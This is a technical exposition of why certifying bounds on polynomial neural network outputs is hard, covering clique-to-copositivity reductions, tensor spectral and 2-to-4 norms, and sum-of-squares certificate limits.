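### From cliques to copositivity

A clique in a graph is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other by edges. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size was one of the first problems known to be NP-complete, as Hillar and Lim (2009) recall in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard*. Let ω be the size of the largest clique, and let A be the adjacency matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins vertices i and j, and 0 otherwise.

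Motzkin and Straus found in 1965 that a quadratic form encodes ω. Give each vertex i a weight zᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights add up to 1. The set of all such z is the simplex, and on it

max z'Az = 1 − 1/ω.

The maximum is at least this large because putting weight 1/ω on each vertex of a largest clique achieves it. Each of the ω(ω − 1) ordered pairs of distinct vertices in the clique then contributes 1/ω², for a total of 1 − 1/ω.

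For the other direction, *Lecture 4* (2016), a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, shifts weight between vertices. Among all z that reach the maximum, take one with as few nonzero weights as possible. Suppose that two vertices i and j both have positive weight but no edge joins them. Moving an amount t of weight from j to i changes z'Az by 2t((Az)ᵢ − (Az)ⱼ). There is no term in t², because Aᵢⱼ and the diagonal entries are zero. One of the two directions therefore doesn't lower the value, and moving weight that way until one vertex has none left gives a maximiser with fewer nonzero weights. This contradicts the choice of z, so the vertices with positive weight must form a clique, of some size m ≤ ω. Within a clique every pair is joined, so

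z'Az = (Σzᵢ)² − Σzᵢ² = 1 − Σzᵢ².

If m numbers add up to 1, their squares add up to at least 1/m, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence z'Az ≤ 1 − 1/m ≤ 1 − 1/ω.

Now take a whole number k and ask whether the graph has no clique larger than k. By the theorem, this holds exactly when z'Az ≤ (k − 1)/k on the simplex, or equivalently (k − 1) − k·z'Az ≥ 0. Let J be the all-ones matrix. On the simplex z'Jz = (Σzᵢ)² = 1, so the condition becomes

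z'[(k − 1)J − kA]z ≥ 0.

Scaling z by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the left side, so the inequality holds on the simplex exactly when it holds for every z with nonnegative entries. **The graph has no clique larger than k exactly when M = (k − 1)J − kA is copositive.**

The entries of M are −1 for each pair joined by an edge and k − 1 everywhere else, including the diagonal, so none exceeds the number of vertices. Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues (2011) explain in *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* that a problem that stays NP-hard when its numbers are small is strongly NP-hard, which rules out even algorithms whose running time may grow with the size of the coefficients. They also describe a proof by Ling and others, also based on Motzkin and Straus, that the problem remains NP-hard for quartics that are quadratic in each of two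 groups of variables.

### The triangle and the five-cycle

With k = 2 the matrix is J − 2A, and the claim is that the graph contains no triangle.

If the graph is itself a triangle, M has three diagonal entries of 1 and six other entries of −1:

q_M(x) = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² − 2x₂²x₃² − 2x₁²x₃².

At (1, 1, 1) this equals 3 − 6 = −3, so the form is not nonnegative, and the coordinates equal to 1 mark the vertices of the 3-clique. In general, if x is 1 on a clique of size m and 0 elsewhere, then q_M(x) = m(k − m), which is negative exactly when m > k.

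The five-cycle, the ring of five vertices used earlier for MAX-CUT, has no triangle. Its matrix has entries of −1 for neighbours and 1 for all other pairs, and z'Mz becomes the Horn form,

H(z) = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅)² − 4(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ + z₄z₅ + z₅z₁).

Many authors also give this name to the quartic that results from setting zᵢ = xᵢ². The theorem says that H is nonnegative whenever all the zᵢ are, and two identities confirm it without any graph theory:

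H = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ + z₄ − z₅)² + 4z₂z₄ + 4z₃(z₅ − z₄),
H = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄ + z₅)² + 4z₂z₅ + 4z₁(z₄ − z₅).

No term on the right of the first identity is negative when z₅ ≥ z₄, and no term on the right of the second is negative when z₄ ≥ z₅. Both cases are needed. The quartic version of H is not a sum of squares, so it is a standard test case for sum-of-squares certificates.

H also reaches zero, for example at (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), where the weight is on a single edge. So the quartic is nonnegative but not strictly positive away from the origin. The hardness does not come entirely from such borderline cases, where a tiny numerical error flips the answer. On the unit sphere, the minimum of q_M is k/ω − 1, which is at least 0 if the largest clique has at most k vertices and at most −1/(k + 1) if it has more, so a verifier can tolerate errors of moderate size.

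The matrix (2k − 1)J − (2k + 1)A gives a quartic whose minimum on the unit sphere is bounded away from zero in both cases. The minimum is (2k + 1)/ω − 2, which is at least 1/k when no clique has more than k vertices and at most −1/(k + 1) otherwise. Deciding strict positivity, which a claim about a margin requires, is therefore just as hard.

### The reduction as a two-layer network

A verifier receives weights, not a matrix M, so the last step is to build a network that computes q_M. For a graph with n vertices, use n inputs and two bilinear layers without biases:

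- In the first layer, W, V and P are all the identity matrix, so hᵢ = xᵢ².
- In the second layer, W is the identity, V is M, and P is a single row of ones.

The output is Σ hᵢ(Mh)ᵢ = h'Mh = q_M(x). The network has 5n² + n weights (130 for the five-cycle), each a whole number between −1 and n. A program can write the network down in time proportional to its size. If a verifier could decide in polynomial time, for any two-layer bilinear network, whether its output is nonnegative, the two together would solve the clique problem in polynomial time.

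Suppose a two-class classifier assigns the scores (k − 1)(Σhᵢ)² and k·h'Ah to its first and second class. Their difference is q_M, so the second score never exceeds the first exactly when the graph has no clique larger than k.

The construction also works when each unit can only square its input, as in the power-two networks of Alexandr and colleagues. Since 2hᵢhⱼ = (hᵢ + hⱼ)² − hᵢ² − hⱼ², the second layer needs one unit for the sum of all hᵢ, one for each edge and one for each vertex. Adding depth does not make the problem easier, because a third layer can multiply q_M by (Σxᵢ²)², which the second layer can also compute. The product has degree eight and the same sign as q_M.

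Deciding whether q_M is nonnegative is hard even when the polynomial is written out in full. The expansion has at most n(n + 1)/2 nonzero coefficients, so its length is not the source of the hardness.

### What this implies for certificates

A clique larger than k in the graph is a short proof that q_M is negative somewhere, but if there is no such clique, there may be no short proof that q_M is nonnegative.

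*Self-concordance is NP-hard* (Lim, 2013) describes the distinction between NP and co-NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a quickly checkable proof, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. Deciding whether q_M is negative somewhere is NP-complete for these matrices, so deciding whether q_M is nonnegative is co-NP-complete. Most researchers doubt that NP and co-NP are equal. If they differ, any sound certificate system with polynomial-time checking needs certificates of more than polynomial size for some nonnegative q_M, so certificate size is an obstacle as well as search time.

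Murty and Kabadi showed that a matrix that is not copositive always has a violating vector with short rational entries. Lim points out that no such guarantee is obvious for cubic inequalities, where the numbers in a counterexample may need exponentially many digits. The problem for general polynomials is NP-hard, but it is not clear that it lies in NP or in co-NP.

### Where hardness begins on each domain

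The degree at which a claim of the form f ≤ b becomes hard depends on the domain. The table combines the result above with results from *The complexity of optimizing over a simplex, hypercube or sphere* (de Klerk, 2006).

| Domain | Degrees with a polynomial-time method | Lowest NP-hard degree | Problem used to prove hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 1 | 2 | Largest clique |
| Box | 1 | 2 | MAX-CUT |
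| Sphere or ball | 1 and 2 | 3 | Largest clique |
| All of space | 1, 2 and every odd degree | 4 | Subset sum or largest clique |

The entry for cubics goes back to Nesterov (2003), in *Random walk in a simplex and quadratic optimization over convex polytopes*. Lim's version of the proof starts from the Motzkin–Straus theorem with zᵢ = uᵢ², so that u lies on the unit sphere. Counting each edge once, the maximum of Σuᵢ²uⱼ² over the edges is (1 − 1/ω)/2. To lower the degree, he adds one variable wᵢⱼ for each edge and considers the cubic

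c(u, w) = Σ uᵢuⱼwᵢⱼ, summed over the edges.

For fixed u, the best w of length 1 is proportional to the vector of products uᵢuⱼ, and c then equals the square root of Σuᵢ²uⱼ². It remains to put u and w together on one sphere. If u has squared length β and w has squared length 1 − β, the cubic shrinks by the factor β√(1 − β), which is largest at β = 2/3, where it equals 2/(3√3). Together these steps give

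1 − 1/ω = (27/2)·(max c)².

For a graph that consists of one edge, the cubic is u₁u₂w, its maximum on the sphere is 1/(3√3), and the right side is 1/2, as it should be for ω = 2. (The corresponding formula in Nesterov's manuscript is off by a factor of √2, as Hillar and Lim note, and de Klerk's survey repeats the slip.)

For a cubic form on a sphere, the useful question is whether it stays below a positive bound b. Replacing x with −x flips the form's sign, so only the zero form is nonnegative everywhere on the sphere. Two bilinear layers can compute a cubic if one input is constant. The first layer computes the products uᵢuⱼ and multiplies each wᵢⱼ by 1 to pass it through, and the second multiplies each uᵢuⱼ by wᵢⱼ. The layers of Abad Rocamora and colleagues each raise the degree by one, so they reach degree three after three layers.

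No polynomial of odd degree is nonnegative on all of space. Let p have odd degree d, and choose a point x at which the terms of degree d do not add up to zero. Along the line through x and the origin, p(tx) is a polynomial in t of degree d, so it goes to plus infinity in one direction and minus infinity in the other. Therefore p is negative somewhere, and any claim that an output of odd degree has an upper or lower bound on all of space is false.

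Deciding nonnegativity is also hard for every even degree above four, because multiplying a quartic by a power of Σxᵢ² raises its degree without changing whether it is nonnegative. Degree two remains easy, since an extra variable makes any linear and constant terms quadratic. Four is therefore the lowest hard degree on all of space, and two-layer networks start at that degree.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

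The theorem is a worst-case result. The networks in its proof square each input separately and store a graph in their second layer, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce weights like these.

The theorem also assumes that the number of inputs can grow. For any fixed number of inputs, algorithms from real algebra decide nonnegativity in time polynomial in the degree and the length of the coefficients. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the running time of these algorithms is at least exponential in the number of variables, so in practice they only work for very small problems. They may work for a control network with four inputs, but not for a classifier with 784 pixels.

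Most results on random matrices suggest that typical instances are hard too. Let W be a large symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is close to 2. This eigenvalue is an upper bound on x'Wx over the corners of a hypercube inscribed in the unit sphere. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Wein and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under certain complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a better bound.

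*Average-Case Integrality Gap for Non-Negative Principal Component Analysis* (2020) is closer to the quartics of this section because it restricts x to unit vectors with nonnegative entries. The bound x'Wx ≤ t holds for all such vectors exactly when tI − W is copositive. For a typical large W, the maximum of x'Wx over these vectors is about √2 (1.41), but the largest eigenvalue certifies only t = 2. The paper gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do substantially better. If so, no efficient method can prove that the quartic for 1.7I − W is nonnegative, although it almost always is. The evidence is a reduction from the statistical problem of distinguishing pure noise from noise with a hidden structure. Tests based on low-degree polynomials fail at this problem, and researchers believe but have not proved that such tests are as powerful as any efficient algorithm.

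For random graphs, the evidence of hardness concerns only sum-of-squares proofs. If each possible edge among n vertices is present with probability 1/2, the largest clique typically has about 2 log₂ n vertices. Sum-of-squares proofs of any fixed degree can only certify an upper bound of roughly √n, which is much larger for large n. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (2020) generalises the technique behind this result to other problems with random inputs.

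The eigenvalues of the random matrix W are spread over the whole range from −2 to 2, but Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues in their trained digit classifier were non-negligible. Such structure can reduce the size of the problem. Lasserre (2026) notes in *Benign cubic and quartic forms on the sphere* that if a polynomial depends on only m linear combinations of its variables, minimising it over the sphere in n variables reduces to minimising it over a ball in m variables. Verifying a two-layer network whose first layer depends on only ten linear combinations of the pixels is therefore a ten-variable problem, however many pixels there are. A trained network probably has this property only approximately, so the verifier would have to bound the effect of the combinations it drops.

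Lasserre calls a form benign if every local minimum on the sphere is also global, so that a descent method that reaches a local minimum has found the true minimum. All quadratic forms are benign, but clique quartics need not be. For example, if a graph consists of one edge and a separate triangle, and k = 2, then on the unit sphere q_M has a local minimum of 0 where the two vertices of the edge have equal weight, while its global minimum of −1/3 lies on the triangle. Descent that starts close enough to the local minimum converges to it and does not find a point where q_M is negative.

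Among the benign quartics that Lasserre identifies are some of the form

f(t, y) = ρ(t² + |y|²)² + t²·y'Cy,

where t is one variable, y is a vector of the others, and C is a symmetric matrix. He gives an exact semidefinite criterion for when such a form is benign. Its minimum is also easy to compute directly. On the unit sphere f equals ρ + t²·y'Cy, and if the smallest eigenvalue λ of C is negative, the minimum is ρ + λ/4, reached when t² = 1/2.

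The minimum is already easy to find within the family, so benignity is more useful if it survives changes that take a form out of the family. Lasserre proves this for some families of cubics, which stay benign under any sufficiently small change to their coefficients. For the quartics above, he guarantees it only for changes to ρ and C. He makes no claim about how common benign forms are, and whether training tends to produce them is a separate question. A verifier would also have to prove that a given form is benign before treating the result of a descent as a lower bound.

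## Bounding the maximum on a sphere: tensor norms and limits of approximation

A rough upper bound is often good enough. If a method's upper bound is always at most γ times the maximum of f on the unit sphere, it proves every claim f ≤ b for which the true maximum is at most b/γ. The clique quartics don't rule out such a method, because they require a verifier to distinguish maxima that are close together. For a graph whose largest clique has size ω, the quartic Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ² has maximum 1 − 1/ω on the unit sphere, so largest cliques of size 10 and 11 give maxima that differ by only about 1%.

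An approximation factor γ is much more useful for proving that an output stays below a limit well above its maximum than for proving that a margin m is positive. To prove that m is positive, one can bound the maximum of C − m, where C is the largest value of m on the sphere. With γ = 2, this is guaranteed to work only if the smallest value of m is more than half the largest.

### Spectral norm and eigenvalues

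A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a matrix is the case with two. A quartic form f has a symmetric tensor T with four indices such that

f(x) = Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ.

Each coefficient of f is divided equally among the entries of T whose indices are reorderings of one another, so 6x₁²x₂² gives six entries equal to 1. The spectral norm of a tensor is the largest absolute value of the corresponding sum when each index can have its own unit vector. By a theorem of Banach, a symmetric tensor reaches this maximum with the same vector for every index, so the norm of T is the largest value of |f| on the unit sphere. For a symmetric matrix, the norm is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue.

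The weights of one bilinear layer also form a tensor with three indices, whose entry bᵢⱼₖ multiplies xᵢxⱼ in output k. After symmetrisation in i and j, the tensor's spectral norm is the greatest length that the layer's output vector can have when x has length 1. Hillar and Lim prove in *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* that deciding whether a given number is the spectral norm of such a tensor is NP-hard, even if the tensor is symmetric in all three indices. So although one eigenvalue computation bounds each output exactly, the length of the output vector, whose square is a quartic form in x, is hard to bound exactly.

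Eigenvectors also generalise. A unit vector x is an eigenvector of f with eigenvalue λ if

Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ xⱼxₖxₗ = λxᵢ for every i,

where the sum runs over j, k and l. The left side is a quarter of the gradient of f, so eigenvectors are the points where f is stationary on the sphere, and λ is the value of f there. All this holds for matrices too, except that a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only n eigenvectors, up to sign. The quartic 3x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ already has four in two variables: (1, 0) with eigenvalue 3, (0, 1) with eigenvalue 2, and (√0.4, ±√0.6) with eigenvalue 1.2. A form Σ cᵢxᵢ⁴ with positive coefficients has (3ⁿ − 1)/2 of them, one for each nonempty set of variables and each choice of relative signs. For 784 variables that is more than 10³⁷³, so a verifier can't list them all and take the largest eigenvalue.

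Even testing for one specific eigenvalue can be hard. For a tensor with three indices, an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is a nonzero x at which n quadratic forms all vanish. For a bilinear layer with n inputs and n outputs, this is a nonzero input that the layer maps to zero. Hillar and Lim encode graph colouring as the question of whether such an input exists. They represent three colours by the complex cube roots of 1 and give each vertex i a complex number xᵢ, stored as two real variables. Some of the equations force every xᵢ to be a cube root of 1, up to a common scale. For each edge, the equation xᵢ² + xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ² = 0 then forces the two colours to differ, since the left side would be 3xᵢ² if they were equal. A graph with four vertices becomes a system of 35 quadratic equations in 35 real unknowns. Deciding whether a graph has a proper 3-colouring is NP-complete, so deciding whether such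 an input exists is NP-hard.

Their theorem is much weaker for approximation. It is NP-hard to compute the spectral norm to within a relative error of about 1/(2N²), where N is the input size. This rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both N and 1/ε for relative error ε. But when N is 1,000, the excluded precision is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and 1% is usually enough for verification.

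### Power iteration and local maxima

Power iteration is a simple way to find the eigenvector of a matrix Q whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. Each step multiplies x by Q and rescales the result to length 1. For a quartic form f, the corresponding step replaces x with the rescaled gradient of f at x. If f is convex, a step never lowers f, because f lies on or above its tangent plane at x and the new point is where that plane is highest on the sphere. If f isn't convex, adding a large enough multiple of |x|⁴ makes it convex and changes f on the unit sphere only by a constant.

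The quadratic 3x₁² + 2x₂² and the quartic 3x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ both have their maximum, 3, at (1, 0). On the quadratic, each step multiplies the ratio r = x₂/x₁ by 2/3, so the iteration converges to (1, 0) from every start with x₁ ≠ 0. On the quartic, each step replaces r with (2/3)r³, which moves the ratio toward zero if r² < 3/2 and away from zero if r² > 3/2. From the start (0.6, 0.8), the ratio goes through 1.33, 1.58, 2.63 and 12.1, and the iteration converges to (0, 1), a local maximum where the quartic is only 2. About 44% of the starting points on the circle lead to this local maximum.

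More variables make this worse. Suppose a quartic in 784 variables has coefficient 3 on x₁⁴ and 2 on every other fourth power. The iteration converges to the axis of the variable with the largest √cᵢ|xᵢ| at the start, so only about 1% of random starts reach the maximum. The maximum of a trained network's quartic can rarely be read off the formula, as it can in this example.

The value 2 at (0, 1) is only a lower bound on the maximum, so it doesn't support the false claim that f ≤ 2.5. For a matrix, a Cholesky factorisation could confirm an upper bound. The corresponding test for a quartic is whether b|x|⁴ − f is nonnegative everywhere, which is NP-hard to decide.

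### The 2-to-4 norm

Much of what researchers know about rough bounds concerns one family of quartics. For a matrix A with n columns and rows a₁', ..., aₘ', let

f(x) = (a₁'x)⁴ + ... + (aₘ'x)⁴.

The 2-to-4 norm of A is the fourth root of the maximum of f on the unit sphere. A two-layer network of squares computes f. The first layer squares m linear functions of the input, and the second squares the results and adds them. Since f is never negative, only the upper bound is difficult.

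The norm measures how much an input can concentrate the network's activity in a few units. If y = Ax has length 1 and k nonzero entries of equal size, then Σyᵢ⁴ = 1/k. The sum ranges from 1/m, when all m units are equally active, to 1, when only one unit is active.

In *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications*, Barak, Brandão and colleagues (2012) connected this norm to a problem about graphs. In a graph where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, the expansion of a set S of vertices is the probability that a random edge starting in S ends outside it. In a small-set expander, every set containing at most a small fraction δ of the vertices has expansion close to 1.

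Suppose instead that some small set S keeps many of its edges inside. The vector that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere then has a substantial component in the span of the top eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. This vector is also sparse, so the projector onto that span, which maps each vector to the nearest point in the span, has a large 2-to-4 norm. This direction was already known. Barak and colleagues added the converse, that a large norm implies the existence of a small set with poor expansion. They take the vector y in the span that maximises the ratio of the 4-norm to the 2-norm. The entries of y vary slowly along edges, so y is also large on the neighbours of the few vertices where it is largest. If the graph were a small-set expander, these neighbours would be so numerous that Σyᵢ⁴ would exceed its supposed maximum.

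Raghavendra and Steurer's Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis states, roughly, that it is NP-hard to certify that a graph is a small-set expander. It implies the Unique Games Conjecture. If the hypothesis holds and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor.

### Hardness under the exponential time hypothesis

Barak and colleagues also gave evidence that relies on the exponential time hypothesis instead of small-set expansion. Under this hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time at least exp(cn) in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

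The hardness proofs use known reductions to a problem in quantum information to turn a 3-SAT instance into a matrix A whose norm depends on whether the instance has a solution. One version produces a matrix of polynomial size, but the two possible norms differ only by a factor of about 1 + 1/n, up to logarithmic terms. This proves that very precise approximation is NP-hard. Combining k copies of the matrix raises both the factor and the matrix size to the k-th power. Reaching a constant factor takes about n copies, which makes the matrix too large to prove NP-hardness.

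Another version starts from a constant gap but uses a matrix with m ≈ exp(√n) rows, up to logarithmic terms in the exponent. A constant-factor approximation algorithm running in time polynomial in m would then solve 3-SAT in roughly exp(√n) steps, contradicting the exponential time hypothesis. By the same argument, the hypothesis also rules out achieving a factor of exp((log m)^ε) in time m^((log m)^δ) whenever 2ε + δ < 1, even when A is a projector.

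| Accuracy asked of a polynomial-time algorithm for the 2-to-4 norm | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Relative error of about 1/n, up to logarithmic terms | P ≠ NP |
| Any constant factor | Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis and P ≠ NP, or the exponential time hypothesis |
| exp((log m)^ε) for some ε below 1/2 | Exponential time hypothesis |
| A fixed small power of n | None known |

Nobody has yet proved that approximating the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor is NP-hard. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) describes such a proof as a necessary step towards proving the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis. The same work proves constant-factor hardness, under randomised reductions, for related norms that replace 2 and 4 with exponents p < q that are both below 2 or both above it. For the 2-to-4 norm itself, Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms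 with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, still list only the NP-hardness of computing it to high precision and the result under the exponential time hypothesis. They note that no result rules out a constant-factor algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n).

One limit doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it applies only to sum-of-squares (SOS) methods. An SOS certificate of degree k proves f ≤ b on the unit sphere by writing b|x|ᵏ − f·|x|ᵏ⁻⁴ as a sum of squares. Harrow, Natarajan and Wu proved that approximating the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor this way requires a degree that grows almost as fast as log n, as Hopkins and Tiegel recount.

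### A search that is faster than exponential

Barak and colleagues' algorithm for constant factors rests on an observation about dimension. If the columns of A are orthonormal, Ax has the same length as x. The squared lengths of the m rows add up to n, so some row satisfies |aᵢ|² ≥ n/m. At x = aᵢ/|aᵢ|, the single term (aᵢ'x)⁴ is at least n²/m². The smallest possible maximum of f is 1/m.

If n is larger than C²√m, then n²/m² exceeds C⁴/m, and the norm is more than C times its smallest possible value, so the algorithm can immediately report that the norm is large. Otherwise, x has at most C²√m coordinates, and searching a fine grid of points on the sphere takes time exponential in √m instead of m.

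For networks with far more hidden units than inputs, this saves nothing. If m is at least n², then √m is at least n, so the search is exponential in the number of inputs. Hopkins and Tiegel call this the typical regime of interest.

### A cheap bound from flattening

Let z be the vector of all n² products xᵢxⱼ. Since |z| = |x|², z has length 1 when x does. Every quartic form f equals z'Fz for some symmetric n² × n² matrix F, so the largest eigenvalue of F is an upper bound on f over the unit sphere. This step, called flattening, is a relaxation because it maximizes over all unit vectors z, including those that don't come from any x.

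For a sum of fourth powers, the natural choice is F = Σ(aᵢ⊗aᵢ)(aᵢ⊗aᵢ)', where aᵢ⊗aᵢ lists all products of two entries of aᵢ. F has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the m-by-m matrix with entries (aᵢ'aⱼ)², so instead of building F, the verifier can square each entry of AA' and compute the largest eigenvalue of the result.

For the three unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which lie at 120° to one another, each pairwise inner product is −1/2. The matrix of squared inner products therefore has 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.5. Expanding the fourth powers gives f(x) = (9/8)|x|⁴, which is 1.125 everywhere on the unit circle, so the flattening bound of 1.5 is a third too high.

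The cause is visible in F. With the products in the order x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂², its rows are

- (9/8, 0, 0, 3/8)
- (0, 3/8, 3/8, 0)
- (0, 3/8, 3/8, 0)
- (3/8, 0, 0, 9/8)

The six entries equal to 3/8 all multiply the same monomial, x₁²x₂², so redistributing their sum among those six positions doesn't change f. Putting the whole sum on the two middle diagonal positions, split equally, turns F into 9/8 times the identity, and the bound becomes exact. Minimizing the largest eigenvalue over all such redistributions is a semidefinite program, and for quartics it gives the SOS bound of degree four.

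Without redistribution, the flattening bound gets looser as the dimension grows. For any number of variables n, a sum of fourth powers can equal a multiple of |x|⁴, which is constant on the sphere. The flattening bound is then (n + 2)/3 times the true value, or 262 times for 784 variables.

Hopkins and Tiegel give a short proof that for sums of fourth powers the bound is never more than n times too high. Arrange a unit vector z with n² entries as an n-by-n matrix Z, which one may take to be symmetric, with eigenvalues λᵣ and unit eigenvectors vᵣ. The squares of the λᵣ add up to 1. Then

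z'Fz = Σᵢ(aᵢ'Zaᵢ)² = Σᵢ(Σᵣ λᵣ(aᵢ'vᵣ)²)² ≤ Σᵣ f(vᵣ),

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The right side has n terms, none of which exceeds the maximum of f.

Papers on this problem usually state approximation factors for the norm, which is the fourth root of the maximum of f. A factor of n^(1/4) in these papers is therefore a factor of n for the network's output.

### A better polynomial-time bound

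Hopkins and Tiegel improve this factor from n to √n. For a unit vector v, define the matrix M_v = Σ(aᵢ'v)²aᵢaᵢ'. Since v'M_v v = f(v), the value f(v) is at most the largest eigenvalue of M_v. That eigenvalue is at most the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M_v, which is easier to bound. Using this square root in place of the eigenvalue loosens the bound by at most a factor of √n.

The sum of squared entries is itself a quartic in v, and two rounds of eigenvalue computations bound it. For each row i, let μᵢ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Σⱼ(aᵢ'aⱼ)²aⱼaⱼ'. Then

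f(v)² ≤ largest eigenvalue of Σμᵢaᵢaᵢ'.

In the example with three vectors, every μᵢ is 9/8, and the bound on f is √(27/16), or about 1.30. The true value is 1.125, and plain flattening gives 1.5.

The proof also gives a list of on the order of m + n directions, consisting of the coordinate axes, the rescaled rows of A and the top eigenvectors of the matrices above. Evaluating f at each of these directions gives both a lower and an upper bound on its maximum over the sphere, since the maximum is at least the largest value on the list and at most √n times that value. The running time is of order m²n² + mn³.

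| Polynomial-time method for sums of fourth powers | Factor for the maximum of f | With n = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | n | 784 |
| Guth, Maldague and Urschel, after reducing the number of rows | n^(2/3) | about 85 |
| Hopkins and Tiegel | √n | 28 |

The second row leaves out constants and logarithmic terms. All three factors are worst-case guarantees, and the overshoot for a given matrix may be far smaller.

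A class score usually contains fourth powers with weights of both signs, which these guarantees don't cover. Dropping the negative terms still gives an upper bound, but it ignores the cancellation that may keep the score low.

An additive approximation may help if a claim needs a bound on an absolute scale. Since f(x) is at most the largest (aᵢ'x)² times Σ(aᵢ'x)², its maximum on the unit sphere is at most R²λ, where R is the length of the longest row of A and λ is the largest eigenvalue of A'A. Barak and colleagues show that SOS certificates approximate the maximum of f to within εR²λ in time n^(O(log n/ε²)). Hopkins and Tiegel cite a later improvement to n^(O(1/ε²)). This is polynomial for fixed ε, but the exponent is already of order 100 at ε = 0.1. The approximation is also uninformative when the true maximum is far below R²λ.

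### Buying accuracy with running time

For general forms, Bhattiprolu, Ghosh, Guruswami, Lee and Tulsiani proved a trade-off between accuracy and running time in *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* (2016). An SOS certificate of degree k bounds the maximum of a form of degree D in n variables on the sphere within a factor of order (n/k)^(D/2 − 1), with a constant that depends on D. For quartics the factor is of order n/k, so doubling k halves the guaranteed factor.

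The amount of computation rises much faster. Finding a certificate of degree k requires solving a semidefinite program over a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree k/2. With 784 variables, a certificate of degree four needs 307,720 rows and one of degree eight needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. For any α between 0 and 1, reducing the factor for a quartic to about n^(1−α) takes time exponential in roughly n^α. The method guarantees a factor of order n in polynomial time at α = 0 and a constant factor in exponential time at α = 1.

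The proof relies on decoupling, which replaces the repeated vector x in a form with several separate vectors. The usual method multiplies the number of variables by the degree of the certificate, which would cancel the benefit of raising that degree. The weaker version in *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* only doubles the number of variables.

For sums of fourth powers, Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm improves on part of this trade-off by using structure that general quartics lack. It reaches a factor of √n in polynomial time, whereas the general method needs time exponential in about √n for the same guarantee.

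If A is an n-by-n projector, much higher accuracy is possible in time exponential in about √n. Jeronimo, Wu and Xu (2026) prove in *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere* that an SOS-based algorithm of degree about √n/ε approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a factor of 1 + ε. They also give a shorter proof of the general trade-off. The theorem establishes how fast the method converges, but it doesn't give a usable verifier for images, because with n = 784 and ε = 0.1 the degree is of order 280, and degree eight is already infeasible at this size.

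### Random quartics

Degree-four SOS bounds can be loose even for typical quartics, not just for contrived examples. Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and Lee (2016), in *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Maxima of Random Tensors on the Sphere*, study tensors with independent random ±1 entries. For tensors with four indices, with high probability, the true maximum on the unit sphere is of order √n, while the best bound that a degree-four SOS certificate can prove is of order n, which is larger by a factor of about √n.

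Counting directions makes the two sizes plausible. At a fixed unit vector x, the form is a sum of independent terms with total variance 1, so its magnitude is typically about 1. The sphere in n dimensions has on the order of exp(n) clearly different directions, and the largest of that many roughly Gaussian values is of order √n. Flattening replaces x with an arbitrary unit vector in n² dimensions, which has about exp(n²) possible directions, so the maximum is of order n.

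Ignoring constants, the certified bound is 10 times too high for 100 variables and 28 times too high for 784. This factor is larger for higher-degree forms. For a random tensor with q indices, it is about n^(q/4 − 1/2) at degree q, with a correction that depends on q. For the degree-eight form of a three-layer network, it would be of order n^(3/2).

Some random polynomials have accurate certificates. Barak and colleagues consider Σ(aᵢ'x)⁴ for random rows aᵢ with entries +1 or −1. If the number of rows is at least of order n² log n, the degree-four SOS bound on the norm is correct within a constant factor, because the sum then has a similar size in every direction. For 784 inputs, however, this requires millions of hidden units, far more than these networks have.

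### What carries over to trained networks

These results give a reason to expect loose bounds when a network's quartic resembles unstructured noise in many dimensions, but a trained network's quartic need not resemble such noise. The two-layer MNIST network described earlier has far fewer weights than a general quartic has coefficients, so it can produce only a tiny subset of quartics. If such a network depends on only ten linear combinations of the pixels, n is 10 in all the factors above, and the worst-case factor √n for a sum of fourth powers drops from 28 to about 3.2.

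We can bound the overshoot on a particular network, though the random model cannot show how far training reduces the effective dimension or whether the remaining quartic is easy to bound. Power iteration from many starting points gives a lower bound L on the maximum, and flattening or a semidefinite program gives an upper bound U. The upper bound is then too high by at most a factor of U/L. If L is 0.9 and U is 1.1, we have proved that f ≤ 1.2, however loose the method is in the worst case. If U is 25, either the search missed the maximum or the certificate is loose, and more starting points or a certificate of higher degree may narrow the gap.

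## Sum-of-squares certificates and the polynomials they miss

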